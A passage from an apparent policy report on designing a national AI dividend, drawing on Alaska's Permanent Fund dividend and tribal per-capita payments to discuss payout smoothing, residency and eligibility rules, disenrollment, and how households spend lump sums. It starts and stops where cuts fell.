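If the fall came halfway through the fiscal year, the bill would pay about $772 that year and $515 the next. A family of four would lose more than $2,000 a year with little warning. The five-year average would eventually reach the same payment but give the family four years to adjust.

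If the market recovered after one year, the payment under the bill would be $515 for one year and then return to $1,029. Under the five-year average, it would be $926 for five years in a row. The total loss is the same, but many households would find five small cuts easier to manage than one large one.

The smoother rule costs the fund more when prices stay low. In the first year it takes $315 billion, or 9 percent of the fund's value at that time. Over four years it takes $350 billion more than the bill would, which is a tenth of the remaining fund. Alaska's timing doubles that extra amount. The table does not include the effect of the extra withdrawals on the fund. Unless the fund earned enough to cover them, it would shrink and later payments would be lower than those shown.

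An AI fund that kept all its shares could not raise cash equal to 9 percent of its value from company dividends. A designer who wants to average over many years should let the fund sell shares or have it build up a cash reserve in good years.

A slow rule has another drawback if AI succeeds quickly. Suppose AI companies doubled in value while many people lost their jobs. The bill would pay about $2,060 in the first full year, but the five-year average would pay only $1,235. People who needed the money at once would have to wait for the average to catch up. But if AI stocks crashed and brought on a recession, people would be better off with the five-year average. It seems better for a dividend that people use to pay regular expenses, while the bill's rule is better if the main purpose is to insure workers against sudden automation.

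### Promising a sum or a share

A government could avoid the averaging problem by promising everyone a fixed amount. Alaska came close to this in 2025. Legislators normally set aside a total, so the payment depends on how many people qualify. That year they wrote $1,000 per person into the budget, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). If they had set aside $600 million instead, each person would have received $1,000 with 600,000 recipients, but $968 with 620,000. Under a fixed payment, everyone would still receive $1,000 and the state would pay for the extra 20,000 people.

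Alaska's promise lasted only a year, and a permanent one would be much riskier. If the AI fund had promised $1,029 a year for life and then lost half its value, the payments would take 10 percent of the fund in the first year. Even if the remaining investments earned 7 percent a year, the fund would run out in the sixteenth year. Paying out 5 percent of the fund's current value each year can never empty it, although the payments can become very small.

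### How much a fund can pay out

A fund also has to keep up with prices. If inflation is 3 percent and the fund pays out 5 percent at the start of each year, it must earn about 8.4 percent on the remaining 95 percent to keep its purchasing power. Alaska's fund averaged 8.9 percent a year over about three decades, according to a presentation in the Alaska Legislature file, while US prices rose by a little under 3 percent a year. On that record, the fund could afford to pay out 5 percent a year. But yearly returns ranged from a loss of 18 percent to a gain of nearly 26 percent, and the returns of a fund invested in a single industry would probably vary more.

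If the AI fund earned only 6 percent a year, its payment would lose more than a third of its purchasing power in 20 years, falling from $1,029 to about $655 in today's money. A 4 percent draw would start at $824 and decline more slowly.

The 5 percent rate pays more than the 4 percent rate for the first 22 years and less in every year after that. This holds for any return, as long as both versions of the fund earn the same one, because the lower rate always leaves more money invested. A 60-year-old would probably do better with the 5 percent rate, while a newborn would probably do better with the 4 percent rate.

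## Deciding who counts as a resident

Alaska's first dividend law, passed in 1980, would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in the state since statehood in 1959. Someone who had arrived within the past year would have received $50, and someone who had been there since 1959 would have received $1,050. The state expected the dividend to be nearly four times as large by 1985, which would have widened the gap. At $200 per year of residence, a resident since 1959 would have collected about $5,400 in 1985 and a newcomer $200.

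### *Zobel v. Williams*

The Zobels, a married couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued the state in 1980. They argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection and penalized people for moving from one state to another. A trial judge agreed, but the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the law by three votes to two. The U.S. Supreme Court froze the payments while it considered the case, then struck the law down by eight votes to one in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

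Under the most lenient equal-protection test, a state may treat people differently if the distinction rationally serves a legitimate purpose. Alaska offered three purposes. The first was to encourage people to stay, and the second was to encourage careful management of the fund. The state argued that if residents expected to share the money equally with a much larger population in 20 years, they would push for risky investments and rapid drilling now. The third purpose was to reward people for what they had contributed to Alaska over the years.

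Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that the first two purposes could not justify paying people for the 21 years before the law existed. A bonus offered in 1980 could not persuade anyone to stay in Alaska in 1965. He rejected the third purpose altogether. He asked what would stop a state from setting university tuition or taxes by length of residence if it could pay cash that way. He also quoted a state legislator who had pointed out that Alaska could not have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

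Burger did not decide whether Alaska could reward only the years after the law passed. Justice William Brennan, joined by three others, doubted that it could. If every state paid longtime residents more, anyone who moved would start again at the lowest payment, and fewer people would move. He also thought that length of residence was a poor measure of what a person had done for the state.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but not with Burger's reasoning. She thought a state could legitimately reward past contributions, for example by paying people according to their years of volunteer work. She objected that Alaska's plan violated the Constitution's Privileges and Immunities Clause by giving people who moved from other states a lesser form of citizenship. She would probably have accepted a dividend that rose with age, because a 25-year-old arriving from Texas would get the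 same amount as one born in Alaska.

Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, saw the dividend as ordinary economic policy that judges should leave to the state. He wrote that early residents had put up with high costs and poor services, and that legislators could reasonably decide to recognize that.

O'Connor seems right that rewarding contributions can be proper, but the plan measured them badly. An engineer who came in 1975 to build the pipeline would have received less than a neighbor who had lived in Alaska since 1959 and had nothing to do with oil.

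### Proving an intent to stay

The justices ruled on June 14, 1982, the same day the first equal checks went out, so legislators evidently had a replacement ready. The current law gives every eligible person the same amount, but newcomers must have been residents for a whole calendar year before they apply. Burger had distinguished this kind of waiting period from Alaska's original plan because the waiting period tests whether someone has really settled in the state.

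Someone who became a resident in Alaska on December 31, 2024, could apply in early 2026 and receive a first payment that October, after 21 months. Someone who arrived two days later would have to wait until October 2027, or 33 months. The 1980 plan would have given both of them a small payment for their first year, adjusted for the number of months they had lived there.

A 1999 opinion from the Alaska Department of Law defines a resident as someone who is physically in Alaska and intends to remain indefinitely, or who is away but intends to return and remain. Officials cannot observe intent, so the state looks for actions that contradict it. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Eligibility Requirements* bars applicants who have claimed residency or a residency-based benefit anywhere else since the qualifying year began. The Alaska Statutes' *Eligibility* (2024) also requires applicants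 to have spent at least 72 consecutive hours in Alaska during the previous two years.

These checks can wrongly flag residents as ineligible. The division denied 2024 dividends to a father and his young son partly because the father's military employment records listed another state as his residence. He appealed and showed that the entry was an administrative error, according to the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings' decision in *In the Matter of L. X. and N. X. (Minor)*.

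The date when residency begins can also be unclear. In a case that began with a 2022 lawsuit, a divided Alaska Supreme Court held that people can become residents on arrival if they intend to make a permanent home in the state, even if they then leave to collect their belongings (Juneau Empire, *Alaska Supreme Court decides key question*).

### Students, soldiers and members of Congress

A resident who spends more than 180 days of the qualifying year outside Alaska loses the dividend unless the state allows the reason for the absence. The allowed reasons include full-time study, active military service, medical treatment and service in Congress.

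Each exception has needed limits, and people have challenged those limits. A soldier named Heller applied for a dividend after leaving Alaska on military duty. The division refused because he had not lived in the state for six months before he left. He argued that the rule violated his constitutional rights, but the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the denial in an opinion published by FindLaw.

The opposite problem is people who leave and may never come back. Alaska used to cut off people who had collected ten dividends in a row while spending most of each year elsewhere, with an exception for members of Congress and their staff. Under this rule, Alaska denied a dividend to Lt. Cmdr. Tiko Crofoot, an Alaskan in the Navy whose postings had kept him out of the state for more than ten years. Eric Feige, a legislator who supported a bill to change the rule, wrote in *Sponsor Statement* that Crofoot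 was away "through no fault of his own."

Legislators replaced the ten-year cutoff in 2013. The state now presumes that people have given up their residency after five years of long absences, but lets them prove otherwise. A version of the bill in the Alaska Legislature's files lists the evidence officials should consider, including how often the person has chosen to visit, whether they keep a home in Alaska and whether their return depends on events they cannot control. This is fairer to someone like Crofoot, but it takes more work to administer than applying a fixed cutoff. Legislators widened the list of allowed absences again in June 2025, according to the Juneau Independent's *Four new bills become law in Alaska, two with governor's signature* (2025).

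### Same-sex spouses

A husband or wife who goes with an eligible soldier to a posting outside Alaska can keep collecting the dividend. Denali Smith, whose wife was serving in the military outside the state, applied on this basis in 2019. The state's dividend division turned her down because Alaska's statutes still barred recognition of same-sex marriages, although a federal judge had struck down the state's ban in 2014.

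In *Smith v. Dunleavy*, Smith argued that the state was denying her a benefit it gave to other military spouses. The case settled in 2021, and the state acknowledged that it had wrongly denied dividends to same-sex military spouses for years after the 2014 ruling. Throughout that time, the state paid every recipient the same amount, but it decided who qualified using a definition of marriage that the courts had already rejected.

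### People in prison

Alaska denies the dividend to people sentenced or imprisoned for a felony. It also denies it to people jailed for a misdemeanor if they have a prior felony or at least two prior misdemeanors. Any time in jail or prison during the qualifying year is enough.

Prisoners argued that the exclusion denied them equal protection, but the Alaska Supreme Court upheld it in *State v. Anthony* in 1991. The state transfers the amount they would have received to a separate account rather than to other recipients. The account helps pay for prisons, services for crime victims, restitution and treatment programs, as the Alaska Legislature's *CS for Senate Bill No. 167(FIN)* (2026) sets out.

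The rule covers more than new crimes. A man identified as C. M. K. lost his 2024 dividend because he spent time in jail in 2023 for violating probation or parole after an earlier felony, according to the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings' *In the Matter of C. M. K.* The size of the penalty also depends little on how serious the offense was. A repeat offender who spent one night in jail for a misdemeanor in 2021 would have lost $3,284, while a felon who spent all of 2024 in prison would have lost $1,000.

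The exclusion probably affects Alaska Native people most. They made up 40 percent of the state's prisoners in 2025 but make up less than 20 percent of its population, according to KYUK's *Wrongfully convicted Alaskans can now apply for withheld PFDs under new law* (2026).

Until 2026 the state also kept the dividends of people whose convictions courts later threw out. The best-known are the Fairbanks Four, who each served 18 years for a 1997 killing before another man confessed. The Peninsula Clarion's *Case inspires bill to allow dividend checks for cleared felons* (2016) reported that state officials put their lost dividends at just over $27,000 each. Legislators already had a bill to repay such people before them that year, but no such bill became law for another decade.

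The 2026 law passed by a combined vote of 58 to 2 and took effect on September 16. People whose convictions were overturned in court can claim their past dividends if prosecutors dropped the charges or if they were acquitted at a second trial. They do not qualify if prosecutors dropped the charges as part of a plea deal in another case. KYUK reported that Alaska has nine known wrongful convictions, totaling 76 years in prison, and the Fairbanks Four served 72 of those years. Repaying all nine people would therefore cost little more than $110,000, in a program that pays out hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

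### Noncitizens

Citizens, lawful permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum can receive the dividend. People in the country illegally cannot, however long they have lived in Alaska or paid taxes there.

The intent requirement can also exclude people in the country legally. An applicant must be free under federal immigration law to stay indefinitely, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Immigration*. A foreign student whose visa requires her to go home after graduation may want to live in Fairbanks permanently, but the visa prevents her from forming that intent in the legal sense. In effect, the state lets the federal government decide which immigrants can count as residents for the dividend.

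### How many people miss out

The state received 666,213 applications in 2024 and paid 624,489 of them, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue. That leaves 41,724 unpaid, or about 6 percent. Some of these may still have been under review, rather than denied, when the state compiled the figures.

A larger number of people seem not to have applied at all, since the state's population was about 75,000 higher than the number of applications. Many of them had probably arrived too recently to qualify or knew that they were ineligible, but others may have forgotten or missed the deadline. Illness does not always excuse a late application. In August 2025 a hearing officer upheld the denial of a woman's $1,702 dividend for 2024 because her mailed application did not have a postmark of March 31 or earlier. She had been sick, but not sick enough to count as disabled, according to the Alaska Office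 of Administrative Hearings (2025).

An application process can also bring in people who should not be on the roll. In 1982, 1987 and 1988 the state received more applications than it had residents. In 1982 it also paid more people than it estimated lived there, perhaps because that year's payment covered three years and some recipients had since moved away.

### Whether the dividend attracts residents

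One stated purpose of the 1980 law was to reduce turnover in Alaska's population. The justices disagreed about whether it would. Rehnquist thought the prospect of yearly cash would draw people to the state. O'Connor suspected that newcomers' payments were too small to keep them there, and Burger noted that newcomers were the people most likely to leave, so a state worried about turnover should have paid them more. They were reasoning about incentives without data, because the dividend had not yet been paid.

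The state's figures since then show no obvious effect of the dividend on population. The population grew by 5 percent in 1984, the year of the smallest dividend. From 1985 to 1988 the dividend doubled, from $404 to $827, but the population fell from 543,900 to 535,000 as low oil prices hurt the economy. The population barely changed after the record payment of 2022.

These comparisons cannot rule out a smaller effect, since more people might have left in the late 1980s without the dividend, but they suggest that jobs matter much more. A payment of $1,200 would not cover most people's moving costs to Alaska, although $4,800 a year might help persuade a family of four to stay.

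### What a national law would have to settle

A federal AI dividend would avoid many of Alaska's residency disputes. Someone who moved from Texas to Alaska would stay on the same roll, and nobody would need to prove which state they intended to live in. The difficult cases would instead involve people who move into or out of the country.

The Sanders bill does not settle who would qualify. The U.S. Senate text provides for "direct payments to the American people" and also for a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States." An American living in Paris fits only the first phrase. A Mexican citizen living in Houston fits the second but may not count as one of "the American people." The bill defines neither phrase and leaves Congress to decide how to make the payments.

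| Group | Alaska's rule | Choice for a national law |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens abroad | Ineligible after more than 180 days away in a year, unless the state allows the reason | Whether to pay all citizens or only those living in the country |
| Immigrants | Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum qualify after the same wait as citizens | Which legal statuses qualify, and after how long |
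| Prisoners | Lose the year's payment; the state puts an equal amount toward prison costs, crime victims and treatment programs | Whether to pay them, hold the money until release or use it for restitution |
| Newborns | Can qualify for the next year's payment if born by December 31 | Whether to pay from birth or from a cutoff date |
| The dead | An estate can collect a payment for which the person had qualified | The date on which a recipient must be alive |

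None of these choices would change the payment much for everyone else. If the fund paid out $350 billion a year, adding 10 million people to a roll of 340 million would lower each payment from $1,029 to $1,000. Leaving out the roughly two million people in prisons and jails would raise the $1,029 payment by about $6. Designers can therefore base these choices mostly on fairness and ease of administration.

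Whether people have to apply could matter more than any of the categories. If a tenth of the population failed to sign up, 34 million people would get nothing, and they might include many of those who needed the money most. The government could use tax and Social Security records to pay most people automatically and require applications only from those it could not find.

Congress would have more freedom than Alaska to make immigrants wait for a dividend. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court let the federal government make permanent residents live in the country for five years before enrolling in part of Medicare. A similar rule for an AI dividend might be lawful, but it would exclude people who already work and pay taxes in the United States.

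A dividend could also make voters less willing to accept immigrants. Alaska raised a version of this concern in *Zobel*, arguing that a growing population would dilute each person's share. At $1,029 a year, a million new recipients would cost everyone else about $3 each, which is probably too little to notice. If AI became productive enough to support payments of $20,000, they would cost everyone else about $59 each. A waiting period would only delay that cost.

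### People in other countries

The Sanders bill's findings attribute AI's value to humanity's shared knowledge. If contributing to that knowledge gives someone a claim to the gains, people in other countries have one too. Some may have a second claim, because American AI systems could replace workers in India or the Philippines, and those countries' governments would receive no shares in the companies.

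These claims may not require a dividend. People abroad also benefit from using AI, and their governments can tax AI services sold in their countries. Alaska does not pay a dividend to the out-of-state workers who built its pipeline, since they received wages. But most people whose writing went into AI models received nothing for it, and a small, poor country would collect very little from a tax on AI services.

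A national roll excludes all these people without anyone having to judge their claims. A Brazilian scientist whose papers helped train the models might qualify if she moved to Boston and became a permanent resident, although her contribution would be the same if she stayed in São Paulo. *Zobel* would not help her there, because the justices were protecting people who settle in a state, not people who live outside the country.

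If $350 billion were divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43, and Americans would lose 96 percent of their $1,029 dividend. Few American voters would support that. A more modest plan that reserved a tenth of the money for people abroad would lower the American payment to $926 and provide $35 billion a year, enough to give $50 to each of the world's 700 million poorest people. A company making a voluntary pledge such as the Windfall Clause could go further, since it would not have to limit payments to any country's list of eligible residents.

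## Deciding who counts as a member when a group controls its own roll

Anyone who settles in Alaska can eventually collect the dividend, and people the state turns down can take their case to court. A tribe decides who its members are, and someone it removes can rarely appeal to a court outside the tribe. Removal, known as disenrollment, ends a person's per-capita payments and often ends their right to vote in the tribe and their access to tribal housing, health care and scholarships.

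### How tribes decide who belongs

A tribe usually starts from a base roll, a list of its members at some past date. Many come from lists that federal agents drew up in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Some tribes enroll anyone who can prove descent from someone on the roll. Others require a minimum blood quantum, the fraction of a person's ancestry recorded as Indian or as belonging to that tribe. Under a one-quarter rule, someone with one full-blood grandparent qualifies, but that person's child with a partner from outside the tribe does not. *Disenrollment as Citizenship Revocation* (Crawford, 2025) cites a study that found blood-quantum rules in 334 tribes and other rules, such as descent or residence, in 110.

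The old records contain many mistakes. In 1907 a federal agent named Horace Durant set out to trace the living descendants of Ottawa and Chippewa people on an 1870 list. He gathered more than 4,000 pages of notes and found that the "John Ike" on his list was really Georg High. Some people also had good reasons to give false answers. According to a former Cherokee chief, many full-blood Cherokees registered as a quarter Cherokee or less so that they could sell their land, while others with little Cherokee ancestry registered as full-blood to avoid taxes on theirs.

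One entry in an ancestor's record can decide whether a whole family qualifies for membership several generations later. The Colville tribe in Washington State enrolled two families who had applied in 1966, then removed them after the Bureau of Indian Affairs found a discrepancy in an ancestor's recorded blood quantum. The bureau later found a second error, and correcting it made the families eligible, so the tribe re-enrolled them.

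### *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*

In 1939 the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico passed an ordinance that accepted as members the children of men who married outside the tribe, but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member of the pueblo, married a Navajo man two years later. Their children grew up on the reservation and stayed there as adults, but they couldn't vote in tribal elections and would have no right to remain after she died. Martinez and her daughter sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribes to deny anyone the equal protection of their laws.

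The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to one in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), without deciding whether the ordinance was fair. The pueblo had sovereign immunity, so nobody could sue it without its consent unless Congress had clearly allowed such suits, and Congress had not. The pueblo's governor did not share its immunity, but the justices refused to read into the act a right to sue him.

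The act's only federal remedy was habeas corpus, which lets detainees ask a court whether their detention is lawful. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that Congress had wanted both to protect individual members and to strengthen tribal self-government. Allowing more lawsuits in federal court would help with the first aim but damage the second. Members could take their complaints to tribal courts.

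Martinez's children had never been members, but federal courts have since mostly stayed out of disputes over removing members too. In 1996 an appeals court let people banished from a Seneca reservation challenge their banishment through habeas corpus, and a California judge later did the same for people whose tribe had both disenrolled and banished them. Crawford regards these cases as anomalies. Even there, the former members could challenge only how the tribe had removed them, not its power to remove them.

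### What the remaining members gain

Suppose a tribe divides $20 million a year equally among 1,000 members, so each gets $20,000. If it removes 200 of them, the other 800 get $25,000 each, because the $4 million a year that went to the removed members now goes to those who remain.

Removing 1,000 of Alaska's 600,000 recipients would add only $1.67 to a $1,000 dividend. To match the tribe's 25 percent increase, Alaska would have to remove 120,000 people. If a group removes a fraction *s* of its recipients, everyone else's payment rises by *s*/(1 − *s*), so the percentage gain depends on the share of people removed, not the number. Small groups are therefore more vulnerable, because one extended family can be a fifth of a tribe. The gain in dollars also depends on the size of the original payment, so a 25 percent increase is worth $5,000 to a member of this tribe but only $250 to an Alaskan.

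Tribal per capita payments are often around $1,000 a year, but some tribes pay more than $100,000, according to *The Tribal per Capita Payment Conundrum* (Crepelle, 2020). Members of one family removed from a wealthy California tribe each missed out on more than $2.5 million over 11 years, or about $227,000 a year.

Leaders may be most tempted to remove members when profits fall. Crepelle writes that no tribal official wants to reduce payments, especially before an election. If the example tribe's profit dropped to $16 million, its leaders could cut each payment to $16,000, or remove 200 members and keep paying the rest $20,000.

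By the same logic, 501 selfish members could vote out the other 499 and nearly double their own payments, to about $39,900. But 251 of the 501 could then do the same. Anyone asked to support the first removal would have to wonder who would be next, which may help explain why most tribes never start removing members. The same fear can silence opponents once removals begin. Forty members of the Nooksack tribe in Washington State alleged that the tribe had removed them for supporting people it was already trying to expel.

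### A removal that a tribal court reversed

Chief Tumulth signed the 1855 treaty that created the Grand Ronde reservation in Oregon. He died before he could move there, so his name was not on a base roll. Congress ended its recognition of the Grand Ronde tribes in 1954 and restored it in 1983. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Disenrollment* (Galanda, 2015), tribes in this position were especially eager to enroll people so they could rebuild. Tumulth's descendants began joining in 1986.

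The tribal council approved an audit of its roll in 2011, and two years later the tribe moved to disenroll 86 of the descendants. It argued that they had never met the membership rules, because their ancestor had not lived on the reservation or appeared on a base roll.

Grand Ronde owned Oregon's most profitable casino at the time, according to OPB's *Grand Ronde members vote to limit disenrollment* (2022). But the tribe had about 5,000 members, so removing 86 could have raised the others' payments by less than 2 percent. That gain alone seems too small to explain three years of litigation.

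A tribal judge upheld the removals in September 2015. The tribe's appeals court reversed them in August 2016 because the tribe had waited 27 years to correct the supposed error, according to *Leader of Grand Ronde Tribes appears to concede loss in disenrollment case* (2016). Oregon Business' *Grand Ronde disenrollment overturned* explained that the delay had made it hard for the family to collect evidence of its lineage.

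The tribe's chairman called the ruling "a huge infringement on our Tribal sovereignty" and vowed to call the judges into the council chambers to discuss it, according to *Descendants of treaty signer back on rolls of Grand Ronde Tribes* (2016). The enrollment board nevertheless complied. It dropped its cases against 67 descendants on October 3, and the next day the tribe announced they could use its services again, according to Rhodes (2016), in *Enrollment Board dismisses Chief Tumulth disenrollment cases*. By then they had missed a tribal election, according to Red Lake Nation News' *Babaamaajimowinan (Telling of news in different places)* (2016). In 2022 Grand Ronde's members voted to limit future disenrollment.

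### Removals at Pala and Chukchansi

The Pala Band of Mission Indians in southern California removed 160 people in 2011 and 2012. Officials questioned their ancestry, but critics suspected the real reason was money. The tribe had cut its monthly payments by $500 in January 2012, and many of the removal letters went out the next month. The timing suggests the critics may be right, but the 2011 removals came before the cut, and the tribe was also in the middle of a political conflict.

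Pala had belonged to an intertribal court that could have heard the dispute. The tribe's executive committee withdrew from the court just before removing the members, so those members never got a hearing before an impartial judge.

The Picayune Rancheria of the Chukchansi Indians, also in California, has removed more people than any other tribe. It began removing members in 1992. In 1999 it forced out its chairwoman, and two months later it disenrolled her and 200 others. By 2016 it had removed more than 1,000 people, over half of its peak membership. If casino profit had stayed the same, removing half the tribe would have doubled each remaining member's payment.

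The tribe lost its casino profits when federal regulators closed the casino for 14 months starting in 2014, because fighting between tribal factions had endangered people. The tribe had to borrow on harsh terms to reopen it. A calmer period followed, but in 2022, just before a council election, the tribe removed another 60 to 70 people from its roll, even though its own attorney had written that the tribal constitution plainly entitled them to membership. The tribe was still removing people in November 2023.

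The money clearly mattered to the people who lost it, but it cannot easily explain how the dispute began, because the Chukchansi casino did not open until 2003. Some members may already have been thinking about future profits. The removals of a chairwoman in 1999 and of dozens of voters in 2022 look at least as much like a struggle for control of the tribe as a dispute over money.

### Whether payments cause removals

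Many critics of disenrollment think casino money is the main cause. *Curing the Tribal Disenrollment Epidemic* (Galanda and Dreveskracht, 2015) attributes the rise in removals chiefly to per-capita payments, though Galanda is a prominent opponent of disenrollment. A federal appeals court said something similar in 2013, in a passage quoted by ICT, but only as a passing remark. Two lawyers writing in Tulalip News' *Tribal Membership Revocations* called the link between disenrollment and falling payments "somewhat hypothetical", although they knew of no tribe without a casino that had removed members.

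In 2017 David Wilkins and Shelly Hulse Wilkins published a list of 58 tribes that had disenrolled members. At least eight of those tribes had no casino. They thought tribes had probably removed closer to 8,000 people than 2,000 over two decades. The table combines their list with approximate counts of casinos and payments that Crawford cites from other sources. The counts are from different years, so the percentages are rough.

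| Type of tribe | Number of tribes | Had disenrolled members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casino and per-capita payments | 130 | 30 | 23% |
| Casino but no payments | 120 | 19 | 16% |
| No casino | 324 | 9 | 3% |

One tribe in the bottom row may have had a casino. That row also includes more than 200 tribes in Alaska, many of them small villages where a large casino would never make money. If none of the nine removals happened in Alaska, the rate among other tribes without casinos was about 9 percent.

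The biggest difference in the table is between tribes with and without casinos. Among tribes with casinos, those that paid their members were only somewhat more likely to have removed anyone, and about 100 of the 130 paying tribes were not on the list. If payments were the main cause, the gap between the first two rows would probably be larger. A casino also brings jobs, contracts and political power, which factions can fight over even if nobody receives a check.

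Tribes that open casinos may have differed from other tribes to begin with. Anna Malinovskaya tried to account for this in a paper excerpted in Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship Shows Tribes with Gaming Operations are 30% More Likely to Disenroll Members* (2021). She used geography, such as a reservation's distance from a large city or an interstate highway, to predict which tribes would have a casino. Membership disputes don't determine where a reservation is, so if tribes with good casino sites remove more members, the casinos are probably responsible. She found that casinos greatly increased the chance of a removal.

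This is better evidence than the raw counts, but Malinovskaya could not find a similar way to isolate the effect of the payments themselves. Her geographic measures predicted casinos too weakly in the full sample of 327 tribes, and geography might also affect removals directly. For example, people living near a city may be more likely to marry outside the tribe, which would lead to more disputes about blood quantum.

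The timing is ambiguous too. Removals became common in the 1990s, after Congress passed the 1988 gaming law, but tribes had also been gaining freedom from federal supervision since the 1970s. Some membership disputes are much older. The Santa Clara ordinance dates from 1939, and the Colville tribe removed the two families at the urging of federal officials well before the casino boom.

Casinos very likely make it more common for tribes to remove members, and large payments probably add to the risk. The evidence does not show that payments are the main cause, or that tribes that start paying their members will usually start removing some of them.

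### The case for letting tribes decide

Tribes governed themselves before the United States existed, and they argue that a nation that cannot choose its own members does not really govern itself. They also have reason to distrust federal help. When the government was trying to break up tribes and absorb their members, its agents made many of the inaccurate lists that tribes now argue over. In the Martinez case, the trial judge warned that overriding tribal decisions about membership would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it."

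Tribes also have a practical reason to check their rolls. In *American Indian Casinos and Native American Self-Identification*, Antman and Duncan (2023) found that people with American Indian ancestors became more likely to identify as Native American after their states allowed tribal casinos. They found some evidence that the effect was stronger where payments were likely. This suggests that payments could attract new applicants for tribal membership, some of whom may not qualify, although identifying as Native American on a survey is not the same as joining a tribe.

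These are good reasons for a tribe to control admission, but weaker ones for removing someone it accepted decades ago. Crawford, an enrolled member of the Forest County Potawatomi Community, argues that tribes can limit removals without giving up sovereignty, just as independent countries accept limits on stripping people of citizenship. Britain revoked the citizenship of at least 373 people between 2006 and 2017, out of a population of nearly 70 million. The Chukchansi removed more than twice that many from a tribe of perhaps 2,000.

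### Safeguards for a dividend roll

The designers of a national AI dividend would face much less of this temptation at first. Leaving out a tenth of the population would raise a $1,029 payment by only $114. But if AI later supported payments of $20,000, the same exclusion would give each remaining recipient another $2,222 a year, and politicians could campaign on excluding people.

The simplest safeguard is to ensure that other recipients gain nothing from an exclusion, as Alaska does with prisoners' dividends. If the example tribe held the 200 removed members' $4 million in trust, the other 800 would still get $20,000 each. This would take away other members' financial reason to go along with the removals, though a faction could still remove its political opponents.

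An independent office could keep the roll so that elected officials would not decide individual cases. It would need secure funding and published rules. Outside auditors would not fully solve the problem, since some profit from long disputes. One firm spent nearly eight years auditing the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' roll, at a cost of $900,000. An honest office would still have to apply an unfair rule if the voters passed one.

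People also need somewhere to appeal. Grand Ronde's appeals court worked, even though the chairman resented its decision, but Pala's leaders left the court that might have stopped them. A group that joins an outside court could agree to give several years' notice before leaving and to let the court finish any case that begins during that time. Members should keep their votes until the appeal is over. The tribe could hold their payments in trust, though someone who needs the money for rent may not be able to wait three years.

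A time limit on most removals would give members more security. After five years on the roll, for instance, a person could lose their place only for knowingly lying to get it. Crawford points out that fraud requires knowing deception, so a father's lie on an application would not make his young children guilty of fraud. A rule that also allows removal for honest mistakes offers much less protection. In 2005 the Saginaw Chippewa tribe's appeals court in Michigan held that the tribe had a "very, very limited" power to disenroll people for fraud or mistake. Eight years later a tribal judge removed four members, two of whom had died, along with 40 of their descendants.

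An ordinary law granting people a federal dividend might not protect them from losing it. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court let the government stop the Social Security payments of a man it had deported for past membership in the Communist Party, although he had paid into the system for years. Congress could drop a group from an AI dividend without taking away anyone's citizenship, as long as the exclusion did not violate a constitutional right. Shares that people owned in their own names would be harder to take, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

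## Choosing when and how often to pay

Alaska pays the whole year's dividend at once, usually in early October. The date depends on processing time rather than on what suits households. Applications close on March 31, and officials then need about six months to check them and handle creditors' claims, according to *Universal Cash and Crime* (Watson, Guettabi and Reimer, 2020). The Eastern Band pays in June and December and lets members take part of the money early as monthly advances.

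An AI dividend of $1,029 per person would give a family of four either $4,116 once a year or $343 a month. The total is the same, but people may spend a large sum differently from a series of small ones, and some may come to harm in the days after a large payment.

### What Alaskans do when the money arrives

In the standard economic model, a family that expects $4,000 in October spreads the benefit over the whole year, either by saving the payment when it comes or by spending a little more beforehand. So its grocery bill shouldn't jump in October. Alaska is a good place to test this because the dividend is large, comes every year and, under the old formula, was easy to forecast months ahead.

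The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh ran the test in 2003, using a federal survey in which households report their income and spending. Alaskans' everyday spending did not noticeably change when the dividend came. *What do we know about the effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend?*, a research review by Guettabi (2019), points out that the same households did spend more when they received their tax refunds.

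*Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (Kueng, 2018) found that spending did jump. The data came from a personal finance website that automatically recorded users' bank and credit card transactions from 2010 to 2014. The study compared about 1,400 Alaskan users who received the dividend by direct deposit with about 2,200 users in Washington State.

The Alaskans did not spend more on everyday goods and services in the months before the payment. They spent an extra 11 cents of each dividend dollar on these in the month it arrived and a total of about 25 cents after three months, and they did not cut back later. Extra spending on larger purchases such as electronics reached 13 cents per dollar within three months but had shrunk to 3 cents after six, so people had mostly changed when they bought things they would have bought anyway.

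Users in the top fifth by long-run income spent 76 cents of each dividend dollar on everyday goods and services within the quarter, while those in the bottom fifth spent 8 cents, according to Kueng's presentation of the results. Most of the high earners had enough in the bank to spread the spending over the year. Kueng, whom Guettabi quotes, suggests that richer people feel less guilty about wasting a windfall, or that spending freely in October has become a custom.

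The two studies disagree largely because of how the survey measured income. Hsieh compared each family's dividends with its reported income, which many families reported inaccurately. Suppose a family earns $50,000, reports $5,000 and receives $4,000 in dividends. The payment is 8 percent of its income but looks like 80 percent, so a normal increase in spending seems tiny by comparison. In *Revisiting the Response of Household Spending to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, Kueng (2015) reanalyzed the survey using families' total spending in place of their reported income, and the jump in spending appeared there too.

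This explanation is convincing, but 25 cents is probably too high for a typical Alaskan. The website's Alaskan users had an average after-tax income of almost $100,000. Kueng's estimate from the survey, which covers a broader range of households, was about 8 cents.

### What uneven spending costs a household

Spending a dividend quickly is not necessarily a serious mistake. A household that splurges in October has less left for the other nine months, but if the dividend is a small part of its budget, it will hardly notice. Kueng (2015), in *Explaining Consumption Excess Sensitivity with Near-Rationality*, derived a formula for the loss. With the values used in the study, it comes to

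loss ≈ 3 × (*m* × *s*)²

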